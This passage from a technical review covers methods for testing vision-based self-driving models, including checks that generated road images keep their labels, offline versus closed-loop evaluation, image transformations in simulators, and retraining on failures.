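Zhang and colleagues' *DeepRoad* included the earliest check on road images. It runs each image through VGGNet, a network trained on everyday photographs, and extracts one set of values for content and another for texture. It then reduces these to three numbers per image and measures the average distance to the 100 nearest of 600 training images. With a distance limit of 2.5, the check rejects 100% of rainy images, 85% of snowy ones and 21% of sunny ones.

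All of these were real photographs, taken from cars that someone was driving. Zhang and colleagues wanted to hand control to the driver when the model meets unfamiliar conditions, and rejecting the photographs can make sense for that purpose. Using the same method to filter generated tests would remove all the rain images. Some of the distance may also be due to the different cameras and roads in the YouTube videos that supplied the rain and snow images.

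Baresi and colleagues came closer to testing label preservation by checking the road shape in their repainted images. A segmentation network marks the road pixels in the original and repainted images, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how well the two masks match. The check rejects images that score below 0.9. To validate it, they showed people 108 pairs of images, half accepted by the check and half rejected, and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both. People reached a consensus on 87 pairs.

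| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the check | 48 | 3 |
| Rejected by the check | 16 | 20 |

The check caught 20 of the 23 changed roads, a far better record than the VAEs had with digits. Baresi and colleagues report an error of 3%, which is the three misses as a share of all pairs. Of the 51 images that passed the check, 3, or about 6%, had a different road. The check also rejected a quarter of the good images, but this only adds computing time as long as the generator can make more. A less obvious problem is that the segmentation network has to find the road in the altered image. If it fails in fog that a person can see through, the check will remove hard but valid images.

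A check that the road is preserved does not detect changes to anything else. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which alters images with language and diffusion models, reviewers looked at 100 altered driving images. Among the images on which they reached a consensus, the road was preserved in 92 of 93, the vehicles in all 24, and the pedestrians in only 11 of 13. These numbers are small, but if a pedestrian disappears from an image used to test a model that also brakes, the test will record a failure when the model correctly drives on.

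Other teams have measured realism. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), 100 people rated generated lane images 3.89 for naturalness on average and real ones 3.98. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), five raters scored 250 synthetic images for realism and, separately, for physical plausibility, without knowing which images were real. Of these, 228 had a median score of at least 4 out of 5 on both scales. High scores make it less likely that a model failed because of strange textures. They don't measure whether the seed's label is still correct, since the road that now bends left would also be rated as realistic.

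Two recent methods tested on other kinds of images are worth borrowing with some care. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. It computes 13 measures of similarity between each original image and its altered version, and trains a simple classifier on pairs that people have already judged. The classifier labels the pairs on which its confidence is high. A person judges a few of the rest, the program retrains the classifier, and this repeats until no pairs are left. On photographs of power-grid equipment with added fog, rain and snow, and on a public set of everyday images, the method reached an average accuracy of 97%, clearly better than a threshold on VAE error alone.

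This should transfer well to road images, because the classifier learns from human judgements about the transformations. Ghobari and colleagues label a snow scene "invalid" both when nothing is visible and when the snowflakes are nonsensical. A driver could perhaps still steer in the second case, so the main change needed for driving tests is to have people label the two faults separately.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, try to make fewer bad images in the first place. Their generator builds each image from an internal code $w$, and they pull that code towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

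$$w'=\bar{w}+\psi(w-\bar{w}),\qquad 0<\psi\le 1.$$

At ψ = 0.6, the code keeps 60% of its distance from the average. On handwritten digits, this raised the share of tests that people accepted from 11 in 25 to 20 in 25, but the images became less varied. Merabishvili and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to more complex images. Road scenes add another reason for doubt, because the average scene in most recordings is an ordinary road in decent weather, and pulling every image towards it could weaken the fog or sharp bend that the tester wanted.

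### A checking procedure

None of these tools answers all four questions, so a tester has to combine an automatic check on the label with a modest amount of human work. For a steering model, it could go like this:

1. Before generating anything, write down what a person must be able to see in a valid image, such as the course of the lane for the next few seconds of driving, and which changes to the scene would change the right answer.
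2. If a generator has redrawn the scene, compare the road's outline in the seed and the new image automatically. For a model that also brakes, check that vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights are still there. A change in brightness leaves all of these in place and can skip this step.
3. For each transformation and strength, draw a random sample of the failures and another of the passes. Mix in some untouched photographs and a few blank frames, to catch reviewers who aren't paying attention.
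4. Show each image to at least two people who don't know what the model did, and ask whether they could steer from it. Then show it next to its seed and ask whether the road goes the same way. Ask about realism separately.
5. If people reject a large share of the images at one setting, lower the strength and generate again. Otherwise, use the sample to correct the counts.
6. Use a VAE's error, if at all, to decide which images people look at first. Before giving it any larger role, run it on real photographs of fog and rain from which people can steer, and see how many it rejects.

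As an example of the correction in step 5, suppose the fog tests produced 2,000 failures, and people find that 150 of a random sample of 200 are readable and keep their label. About 1,500 of the failures are then real, give or take 120.

Passing images need the same validity check as failing ones, or the failure rate will be wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 foggy images fail, and people cannot see the lane in 50 of the failures and 200 of the passes. Removing only the 50 unreadable failures leaves 150 failures in 950 images, or 16%. Removing the unreadable images from both groups leaves 150 in 750, or 20%.

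## Repeating the tests with the car in motion

A test on one stored image can show that fog shifts the steering by five degrees, but not whether the car would then leave its lane. To find out, the tester has to run a closed-loop test, in which the model's output moves a simulated or real car and the car's new position determines the next image.

### How steering errors add up

Suppose a car with $L$ = 2.8 metres between its axles drives along a straight road at speed $v$, and its front wheels stay turned by a small angle $\delta$. After $t$ seconds, it has moved sideways by about

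$$y\approx\frac{v^2t^2}{2L}\tan\delta.$$

At 30 km/h, a constant error of one degree moves the car 0.9 metres sideways in two seconds and 1.9 metres in three, which takes it out of an ordinary lane. At 20 images a second, an error of ten degrees on a single image lasts only 0.05 seconds, during which the car turns by 1.5 degrees and moves half a centimetre sideways. The next image shows the road at a slight angle, and a model that has learned to correct its course steers back. An offline test with a limit of five degrees would fail the model for this brief, harmless error but not for the dangerous constant one.

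The formula leaves out feedback. As the car drifts, the camera's view changes. A model with a one-degree error in the middle of the lane may steer correctly once the car is half a metre off centre, or it may get worse because it was trained on few such views. Tests on stored images rarely show which will happen, since most of the images come from a car that a careful human kept near the middle.

### How well offline error predicts driving

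Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering models for *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* and measured both the models' errors on recorded images and their driving in the CARLA simulator. The models differed in network depth, training settings and amount of training data, which ranged from 0.2 to 80 hours. Each model attempted 25 trips through a simulated town with traffic and pedestrians.

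Among the half of the models with the lowest mean squared steering errors, the correlation between that error and the share of trips completed in a town and weather absent from the training data was only 0.39 in magnitude, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Leaving out the other models probably weakened the correlation, but the result is still relevant because developers usually have to choose among models that are all reasonably good.

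Two of the models had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, yet one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In a closer comparison of two models with similar errors, one crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Codevilla and colleagues also picked the model with the lowest squared error from each of 12 small groups, and it was the best driver in only six of them.

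Other ways of scoring the same recordings worked better. The correlation rose to 0.61 with the average absolute error and to 0.65 when only the steering direction (left, right or straight on) was scored. Adding up the errors over consecutive images, as the drift formula might suggest, did not improve it further. The largest gain came from including images from two side cameras, each facing 30 degrees away from the direction of travel, which raised the correlation to 0.77 even with the squared error. The side views probably helped because they resemble what a car sees after it has gone off course, so they test whether the model steers back. Offline tests with generated fog or blur could therefore also use side-camera images as seeds, provided their labels give the steering needed to return the car to its path.

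### Two studies that reached opposite conclusions

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared offline and closed-loop tests on three models from the Udacity contest. They generated 90 driving scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator, with different roads, weather and traffic. A model failed the offline test if its average error over a scenario's images was 2.5 degrees or more, and it failed the closed-loop test if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of the lane.

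| Model | Passed both | Failed only in closed loop | Failed only offline | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The tests disagreed in 46% to 63% of the scenarios, nearly always because the offline test missed a failure. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, but the car still strayed more than 1.5 metres. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute such cases to small errors that accumulate. They also looked for conditions, such as straight roads, under which a tester could rely on the offline result and skip a simulation that can take up to half an hour. None of the rules they found was right more than 71% of the time.

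Part of the disagreement comes from the limits the team chose. They matched 2.5 degrees to one metre by assuming a speed of 30 km/h and a reaction time of 2.7 seconds. That works for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. But if the front wheels stay turned by 2.5 degrees, the car drifts almost four metres sideways in that time, so the offline limit was much too lenient. The team reports that halving it did not change the conclusion. The models also drove badly, straying too far in at least 72 of the 90 scenarios. They had learned from real recordings made in sunshine but were tested in simulated scenery, sometimes in rain or snow.

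In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison with Autumn and Chauffeur and found that the tests mostly agree. They used a simulator and a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track, and trained the models separately for each. They objected mainly that the earlier study averaged errors over a whole drive, which dilutes the large errors just before a crash. They therefore scored only the last three seconds, or 63 images, of each failed drive. They took the correct steering angle for each image to be the human's angle for the most similar training image.

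With this scoring, the offline and closed-loop results agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur in the simulator, and in 83% and 86% on the physical car. When Stocco and colleagues averaged over the whole drive instead, the offline test in the simulator missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

However, all the failed drives in this study used corrupted images, and all the safe ones used clean images. The high agreement therefore does not show that offline errors can distinguish fog that a car can drive through safely from fog that makes it crash, which is what a tester would want to know. A tester also can't pick out the last three seconds before a crash until the car has crashed. Both studies can be right, because a model may well make large errors just before it leaves the road, and stored images from a safe drive by another driver contain no such moments.

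### Altering images while the car drives

To apply a transformation in closed loop, a tester puts a small program between the simulator and the model. The program alters each camera image before the model receives it. The model computes its commands from the altered image, the simulator moves the car accordingly, and the camera records the next image from the new position.

Testing with the car in motion makes the test oracle much simpler, because the tester no longer needs a correct steering angle for every image or a tolerance in degrees. The run fails if the car leaves its lane, hits something or takes too long. The altered images still have to be clear enough that a person could drive using them.

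When the car is moving, the image filters must also run quickly. With a filter as slow as zoom blur, every command would reach the car almost three images late, and nobody could tell whether the blur or the delay caused a crash. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore left zoom blur out. They limited filters to 33.3 milliseconds per image, which assumes that the driving model itself takes no time.

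Baresi and colleagues avoided the problem by pausing the simulator until each altered image was ready. Zoom blur could have stayed in the tests with this method. But pausing also hides the model's own computing time, so a slow model looks better than it would on the road.

### The same transformations in two simulators

Lambertenghi's team ran the closed-loop part of their benchmark with DAVE-2 networks that control speed as well as steering. They trained one in Udacity's simulator and another in the simulator for Donkey Car, the same kind of small car that Stocco's team used. Both networks completed all ten test roads on unaltered images. The team then applied the 32 transformations they had kept from their catalogue, each at five strengths on each road, for 50 runs per transformation in each simulator.

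The table shows selected results. The last column gives the separate pixel-labelling model's average score on stored images, where 1 is perfect.

| Transformation | Runs completed, Udacity | Runs completed, Donkey Car | Pixel-labelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.66 |
| Translation | 20% | 64% | Not tested |
| False colour | 24% | 82% | 0.50 |
| Snow | 30% | 96% | 0.64 |
| Fog | 54% | 90% | 0.56 |
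| Phase scrambling | 56% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Stronger saturation | 68% | 46% | 0.65 |
| Scaling | 70% | 46% | Not tested |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% | 0.66 |
| Impulse noise | 96% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Zigzag lines | 100% | 100% | 0.66 |

The transformations rank very differently in the two simulators. The three most harmful were translation, false colour and snow in Udacity, and phase scrambling, stronger saturation and scaling in Donkey Car. A developer who tested only in Udacity would have put contrast low on the list of problems, because the network completed 45 of 50 runs there, but it completed only 26 in Donkey Car.

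Lambertenghi and colleagues think physics probably explains why there were more failures in Udacity. The car in Udacity moves by wheel friction, while Donkey Car calculates the new position directly from the commands. This difference could explain why most transformations did more harm in Udacity, but not why contrast, scaling and saturation did more harm in Donkey Car. The two networks also learned from different scenery and may rely on different colours and edges. Since neither network drove in the other's simulator, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

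The pixel-labelling scores also differ from the driving results. Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark dots over the image, lowered the labelling score as much as any transformation but hardly affected the driving. Snow barely lowered the labelling score but stopped most of the runs in Udacity. The two networks do different jobs, so the contrast is little evidence about offline testing itself. It does mean that a tester can't infer one network's weaknesses from another's.

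A steering test on stored images would also have missed some of the failures because they had little to do with steering. In all 27 failures under stronger saturation in Donkey Car, the car failed to finish within 200 seconds. Under Poisson noise, a kind of grain, the Udacity network drove faster instead. It completed all 50 runs in about 50 seconds on average, compared with 97 on clean images, but its position in the lane was much less steady. The tester should therefore record speed and steadiness along with the completion rate.

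### Searching over roads and transformations together

A mild fog may be harmless on a straight road and cause a crash on a tight bend, so it makes sense to vary the road and the image together. *PerturbationDrive*, the tool from Leonhard and colleagues, can do this in two ways. In the simpler one, it takes a given set of roads and raises the strength of each transformation step by step until the car fails. This finds the mildest setting that causes a failure, if stronger settings are always harder for the car.

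The other way is an evolutionary search. Each candidate test consists of four numbers: how many turns the road has, how sharply it bends on average, which transformation to apply and how strongly. The tool simulates each candidate for 30 seconds, keeps the most promising ones and makes new candidates by varying them. It judges them by four objectives:

- a large average distance from the centre of the lane,
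- a large maximum distance,
- a low value on an indicator computed from timeouts and unfinished runs,
- a long time before the car fails.

The last objective is odd, since a tester with limited computing time would usually prefer early failures. It may help to exclude roads where the car fails immediately. By default, the search runs up to 7,500 simulations, or about 62 hours of simulated driving.

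Such a search works by making small changes to numbers. Strength 3 is close to strength 4, but fog is not naturally close to any other transformation. Leonhard and colleagues therefore ranked 49 transformations by how much they degraded DAVE-2's driving in the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators, across 2,450 combinations of transformation, strength and road. The search represents each transformation by its place in the ranking and varies that number.

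Relying on a single ranking is probably the weakest part of the design. Contrast was the fourth most harmful transformation in Donkey Car but ranked much lower in Udacity, so one ranking can't fit both. With a different driving model, transformations ranked next to each other may have very different effects, and the search would then choose transformations little better than at random. Leonhard's team describes the search but doesn't report any failures it found, so its advantage over random combinations is unknown. A tester could avoid the ranking by running a separate search for each transformation.

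### What altered images cannot test

Altering camera images changes only the model's camera input, not the rest of the simulation. If a tester adds snow, the tyres grip as well as before. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that their generated conditions leave out friction. Other drivers don't slow down in the added fog, and no pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van unless the original scenario had one. A model can therefore pass all of these tests and still respond wrongly when a car cuts in.

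To test such situations, a fuzzer has to change the scene itself. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) present one called SimsV in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. SimsV starts from existing driving scenarios and changes the vehicles and pedestrians in them, including their positions and movements. The simulator then renders the new scene for all the car's sensors. The system under test was Baidu's Apollo 7.0, which combines cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

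Altering images is not enough to test a car with several sensors. If a tester adds fog to the camera image, the lidar still measures a clear road, a combination that real fog would not produce. When the simulator renders the whole scene, the camera and lidar readings match. The simulator also has the position of every pedestrian, so SimsV can detect without human labelling that Apollo has missed one.

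SimsV uses either missed obstacles or neuron coverage as feedback. Measuring coverage took so long that Pham and colleagues had to slow the simulator to a fifth of normal speed. The fuzzer found weaknesses in how Apollo detects obstacles, and some of the resulting scenarios ended in collisions. Pham and colleagues also describe other scene fuzzers, which either change how nearby vehicles drive to reduce the safety distance or search for scenarios in which the car breaks traffic laws.

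Scene fuzzers can only use the weather and objects that the simulator can render. For a camera-only model, altering the images is an easy way around that limit. The conditions Baresi's team generated for lane-keeping models exposed about 20 times as many failures as the simulator's built-in weather and lighting, although most of those failures came from the least realistic images. A tester could also combine the two methods, for example by using a scene fuzzer to place a pedestrian at the roadside and then adding fog to the camera images.

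### Do results from DAVE-2 apply to current models?

DAVE-2 steers from a single image, so one bad image affects it directly. A smear on one lens may have less effect on a newer model with seven other views, and if the model plans a path several seconds ahead, the car can keep following that path when an image is bad. But a model that relies on its memory may keep using an error after the image has cleared.

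Baresi's team compared DAVE-2 and two other convolutional networks with a lane-keeping model built on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. In generated conditions that resembled the training data, DAVE-2 left the lane six times, while the transformer model did so 22 times and also had five collisions. As the conditions became less familiar, the transformer model steered more abruptly, whereas the convolutional models generally steered more smoothly than on the original images. A newer design therefore does not guarantee better results on altered images. In CARLA, the team also tested InterFuser, which combines several kinds of sensor and drives in city traffic. The generated conditions led to 25 red-light violations and three collisions that earlier tests had not exposed.

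Researchers have begun to run similar tests on the latest end-to-end models, which map sensor data directly to driving decisions. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests five of them in closed loop, with strong Gaussian noise in the images, on ten routes from Bench2Drive, a set of short driving tasks in CARLA. Adjusting the models during the drive raised all five driving scores, so none had been driving as well as it could in the noise. The test covers only one transformation, and DAVE-2 completed 86% of its runs in one simulator and 98% in the other under transformations of that type.

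DAVE-2 completed every road on clean images, so the tester could blame any failure on the transformation. In these harder tasks, a model may fail even on clean images. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a success rate of 72% on clean images, which was then the best result on Bench2Drive. The model failed more than a quarter of the routes, although they are only about 150 metres long and the developers had trained it in some of the same towns. To measure the effect of fog, a tester has to run each route with and without it and count the routes that the model completes only without fog. Each version also needs several repetitions because simulated traffic can vary between runs.

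Most of the evidence on models that combine vision with language still comes from offline tests. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that such models predict the car's path more reliably than models without language under most kinds of sensor corruption, though still not reliably enough. Corrupting their written instructions could also make them fail. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests models under glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion, but they answer questions about the images instead of driving.

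General-purpose models are only starting to drive. In *DrivingBench* (2026), four of them controlled a real Toyota Corolla from its camera images, and the car could keep moving while they computed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the short course on its second attempt, but none of the others got halfway. Adding fog to such a test would reveal little until the models can finish the course in clear weather.

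The DAVE-2 results are therefore a poor guide to which transformations will cause problems for a newer model, especially since the order changed even between two copies of DAVE-2. The order can be measured again for a lane-keeping model in less than two days of simulated driving, since repeating all 32 transformations at five strengths on ten roads takes 1,600 runs of about 100 seconds each.

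## Retraining on the failures

Once a fuzzer has found a few hundred failures in fog, a developer can add those images to the training data and retrain the model. Fog failures usually become rarer afterwards. How much the developer can conclude about the model from this drop depends on what they test it on next.

### From a failing image to a new model

The procedure has four steps:

1. Select the images to train on, leaving out near-duplicates and frames from which nobody could steer.
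2. Give each one a label, meaning the answer the model should have produced.
3. Fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further from its current weights.
4. Retest it on ordinary images, on the conditions that caused the failures, and on conditions that played no part in the training.

A good selection of failures for retraining covers different faults. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) stores information about each misclassified image in an "error table", which it uses to generate more training images. Attaoui and colleagues use a search that favours street scenes in which the model labels cars badly and which differ from those already found. Retraining on these scenes raised the model's accuracy by eight percentage points. Berend and colleagues also took into account how closely the failures resembled the training data, and their best gain was 21.5%.

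The labels can come from four places:

| Source of the label | How it works | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed image | Copy the recorded answer | The transformation moves or hides the road |
| Transformation | Change the label along with the image, as when *TigAug* moves a traffic light | The original label was inaccurate |
| Simulator | Read the answer from the simulated scene | A generator paints something that doesn't match the scene |
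| Expert controller | Record what a reliable controller would do from the car's current position | The controller lacks an accurate map of the route |

### Retraining and testing on the same effects

In 2018, Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch, one of their three contest models. They added their fog and rain effects to one Udacity recording and trained Epoch on its original training data plus a random 66% of the resulting images. They then measured its error on the other 34% and on the unaltered versions.

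| Test images | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 |

This test was easy because the training set contained a random 66% of the frames, so about 88% of the test images had at least one adjacent frame in it that was nearly identical and had the same effect applied. The retrained model also had a lower error in artificial rain than on clear images of the same road, which suggests that it had partly memorised the rainy frames. Epoch's original training data apparently didn't include this recording, so some of the gain may come from learning the road. Retraining a second copy on the unaltered frames would have shown how much of the gain came from this.

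In the much larger traffic-light experiments of *TigAug*, Lu's team trained 96 models, one for each combination of transformation, detector and dataset, after adding 20% of the altered training images to the original training set. Mean average precision was 67.5% higher than the original models' on altered test images and hardly changed on unaltered ones. A YOLOv5 model trained on all twelve transformations together scored 0.608 on the altered images, almost as high as the original model's 0.615 on unaltered ones.

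The test images were separate from the training images, but both sets used the same twelve transformations at the same settings, so the gain is little evidence of improvement under other conditions. A tester could learn more from those 96 models by running the rain-trained detector on the snow and fog images.

### Letting a fuzzer choose the training images

Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, moved the fuzzer into the training itself. Training runs in epochs, each of which is one pass through the training set. From the second epoch on, their tool, Sensei, searches for a difficult version of every image:

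1. It starts from a small set of candidate settings, such as "rotate by 1 degree, shift by 2 pixels, shear by −0.15".
2. It makes new candidates by changing one setting at random or by joining parts of two existing candidates.
3. It applies each candidate to the original image, so that changes don't pile up, and computes the model's loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce.
4. It trains the model on the version with the highest loss and carries the best candidates over to the next epoch.

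If three versions have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.9, the model trains on the third. In symbols, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\rho\in S}L(\theta,\,t(\rho,x),\,y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $t(\rho,x)$ is the image $x$ altered with settings $\rho$, $S$ is the permitted range of settings and $y$ is the label. The search handles the inner maximum and ordinary training handles the outer minimum.

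Gao and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every alteration they tried. These are the averages for four networks that recognise German traffic signs:

| Training method | Rotation, shift and shear | The same plus zoom, brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 2% | 1% |
| One random alteration per image | 73% | 43% |
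| Worst of ten random alterations | 84% | 59% |
| Sensei | 88% | 65% |

Most of the improvement comes from altering the images at all. The genetic search adds four to six points over taking the worst of ten random versions. Choosing the images by neuron coverage instead of loss gave 85% in the first column and made training take about 50% longer.

Collecting failures from a finished model and then retraining on them reached only 78%, probably because the model changes as it learns, so a fixed set of failures goes out of date. But the retraining lasted only five extra epochs, which may have put this method at a disadvantage.

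Sensei's rule is risky for steering models because a wrong label also produces a high loss. For example, if a model correctly changes its steering for a strongly rotated image, it gets a high loss against the old label, and the search will tend to pick that image for training. The permitted range therefore has to be set before the search begins, and it has to exclude settings that change the correct steering.

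### An expert controller in the background

A label copied from the seed image is correct for where the human driver was when the camera recorded it, but a car that steers badly in fog soon leaves that position. Lambertenghi and colleagues addressed this in Udacity's simulator. They let their DAVE-2 network drive two new random roads while they altered its camera images with the transformations from their benchmark, at five strengths.

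Meanwhile a conventional controller ran in "shadow mode", computing commands without carrying them out. Its commands steered towards known points along the road and slowed the car when it was far from the lane centre. The controller didn't use the camera, so fog in the images didn't affect its commands, which became the labels for those images. If the car drifted half a metre to the left under the network's control, the label for the image from that position was the steering that would bring the car back.

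The team fine-tuned the network on this data for one epoch and tested both versions on other roads, using the simulator's own weather.

| Condition | Roads completed before | Roads completed after | Filter of the same kind in the fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 78% | Not applicable |
| Fog | 14% | 57% | Yes |
| Snow | 35% | 78% | Yes |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | No |

The paper gives the number of test roads as 15, but its percentages and failure counts fit 14. If there were 14, retraining raised the number of roads the model drove without failure from two to eight in fog, from six to eleven in rain and from nine to eleven in normal weather. The gain of two roads in normal weather could easily be chance. The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, probably contains a misprint, since seven failures on 14 roads before retraining would make the first figure 50%.

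Rain is the most informative result in the table because the network was not trained on a rain filter. The fog and snow results also test generalization to some extent, since the simulator draws fog and snow differently from the filters, but the network had trained on similar images.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The fine-tuned network had also practised on two extra roads and learned from the expert how to return to the lane, which could help in any weather. A control network fine-tuned on the same roads for equally long, but with unaltered images, would have shown how much of the gain came from the altered images.

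*LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns, shows how much a control can change the conclusion. Two fine-tuned versions of a model passed 8 and 9 percentage points more turns on one benchmark than the versions they started from. But a control trained for the same number of steps with no new data gained 5 points, and the fine-tuned versions had no clear advantage over it.

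Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, fine-tuned a driving model after adding one randomly altered copy of each training image, labelled with the recorded steering. They tested the model in a full-size Volkswagen Passat with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, in glare, under heavy cloud and on wet ground. The fine-tuned model handled disturbances such as rain and glare better, and it drove no worse in normal conditions.

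The training data included filters for rain, raindrops and glare, so this is good evidence that artificial effects can prepare a model for the real conditions they imitate. It is weaker evidence about conditions that no filter imitated. Wet ground is probably the closest to such a condition on the team's list. The team had also recorded the training data on this route, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would do on other streets.

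### Keeping some transformations for testing

The main mistake in retraining is to conclude that a model is generally robust because it passes tests on a transformation it was trained on. *RobOT* warns against assuming that retraining on generated tests makes a model more robust.

A developer can still make this mistake after leaving the exact test filter out of training. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) found that the visual similarity between training alterations and test corruptions strongly predicts a model's error. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on new corruptions built to look very different from the standard ones. A developer who trains on Gaussian blur and tests on defocus blur is therefore testing on a corruption much like the one used in training.

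A steering-model developer could divide the transformations like this:

| | For fine-tuning | For testing only |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Fog and snow filters | Filmed rain, drops on the lens, recordings of real fog |
| Light | Brightness and contrast | Sun glare, recordings made at night |
| Camera | Gaussian noise and blur | Dirt covering part of the lens |
| Roads | One set of routes | Different routes |

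The developer should make this division before looking at any results. Suppose the tests then give these failure rates (the numbers are invented), where the control had equally long extra training on unaltered images:

| Test on new routes | Original model | Control | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Fog filter | 40% | 37% | 6% |
| Recordings of real fog | 35% | 32% | 20% |
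| Drops on the lens | 30% | 27% | 26% |

The fine-tuned model's failure rate is 31 percentage points lower than the control's with the fog filter but only 12 points lower in real fog, so much of the improvement applied only to the filter. With drops on the lens, the rate is one point lower, so the developer has no reason to expect better driving in rain.

If the developer adds drops to the training data in response, that transformation moves to the left column and a new one has to take its place. Repeatedly choosing between remedies by their results on the held-out tests also makes those tests less reliable, even if the images never enter the training set. *LaWanle* acknowledges that one of its remedies was chosen after an earlier one had failed on the same benchmark.

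The old fog tests remain useful for checking that later versions of the model haven't lost what they learned. Programmers call these regression tests.

### Wrong labels and worse ordinary driving

A wrong label does more damage in training than in testing, because it teaches the model to steer wrongly, whereas in a test it only causes a false alarm that a reviewer can dismiss. Suppose the correct steering angle for a certain kind of bend is 10 degrees, but a fifth of the training images of such bends are straight roads that a generator has bent without changing their label of 0 degrees. Training on squared error pulls the model towards the average label, which is 8 degrees, so the car takes these bends too wide. Riccio and Tonella found that some generators get far more than a fifth of the labels wrong on images of house numbers.

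Retesting may not reveal the damage done by training on unnatural images. Many of the snow and fog images in *TigAug* hid the traffic lights so completely that people couldn't see them, yet the lights stayed labelled. *TigAug* reports that removing unnatural images from the training data made little difference, and that models trained with them mostly scored slightly higher on the altered test images. But those test images had the same fault, so a detector that had learned to predict where a hidden light should be would be scored as correct.

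Retraining can also make a model worse at what it already did well. Sensei lowered average accuracy on unaltered pictures of clothing from 92.8% to 89.5%, but raised it slightly on traffic signs. In the simulator experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, steering jitter in normal weather rose from 2.32% to 5.20%. Jitter here is how fast the car's distance from the lane centre changes, relative to lane width.

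The jitter figure covers only completed runs, and the fine-tuned network completed two more roads, which were presumably harder. If jitter on the other nine had stayed at 2.32%, those two roads would need to average about 18% to account for the whole rise, so the car probably became less steady on the easier roads as well.

That fine-tuning used only newly collected, altered images. For the Passat, the team kept all the original images alongside the altered copies, and normal driving did not get noticeably worse. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the original images were the reason, but including them requires little beyond extra training time. A developer should also set limits for jitter and for error in normal driving before fine-tuning, and reject a new version that exceeds them even if it drives much better in fog.
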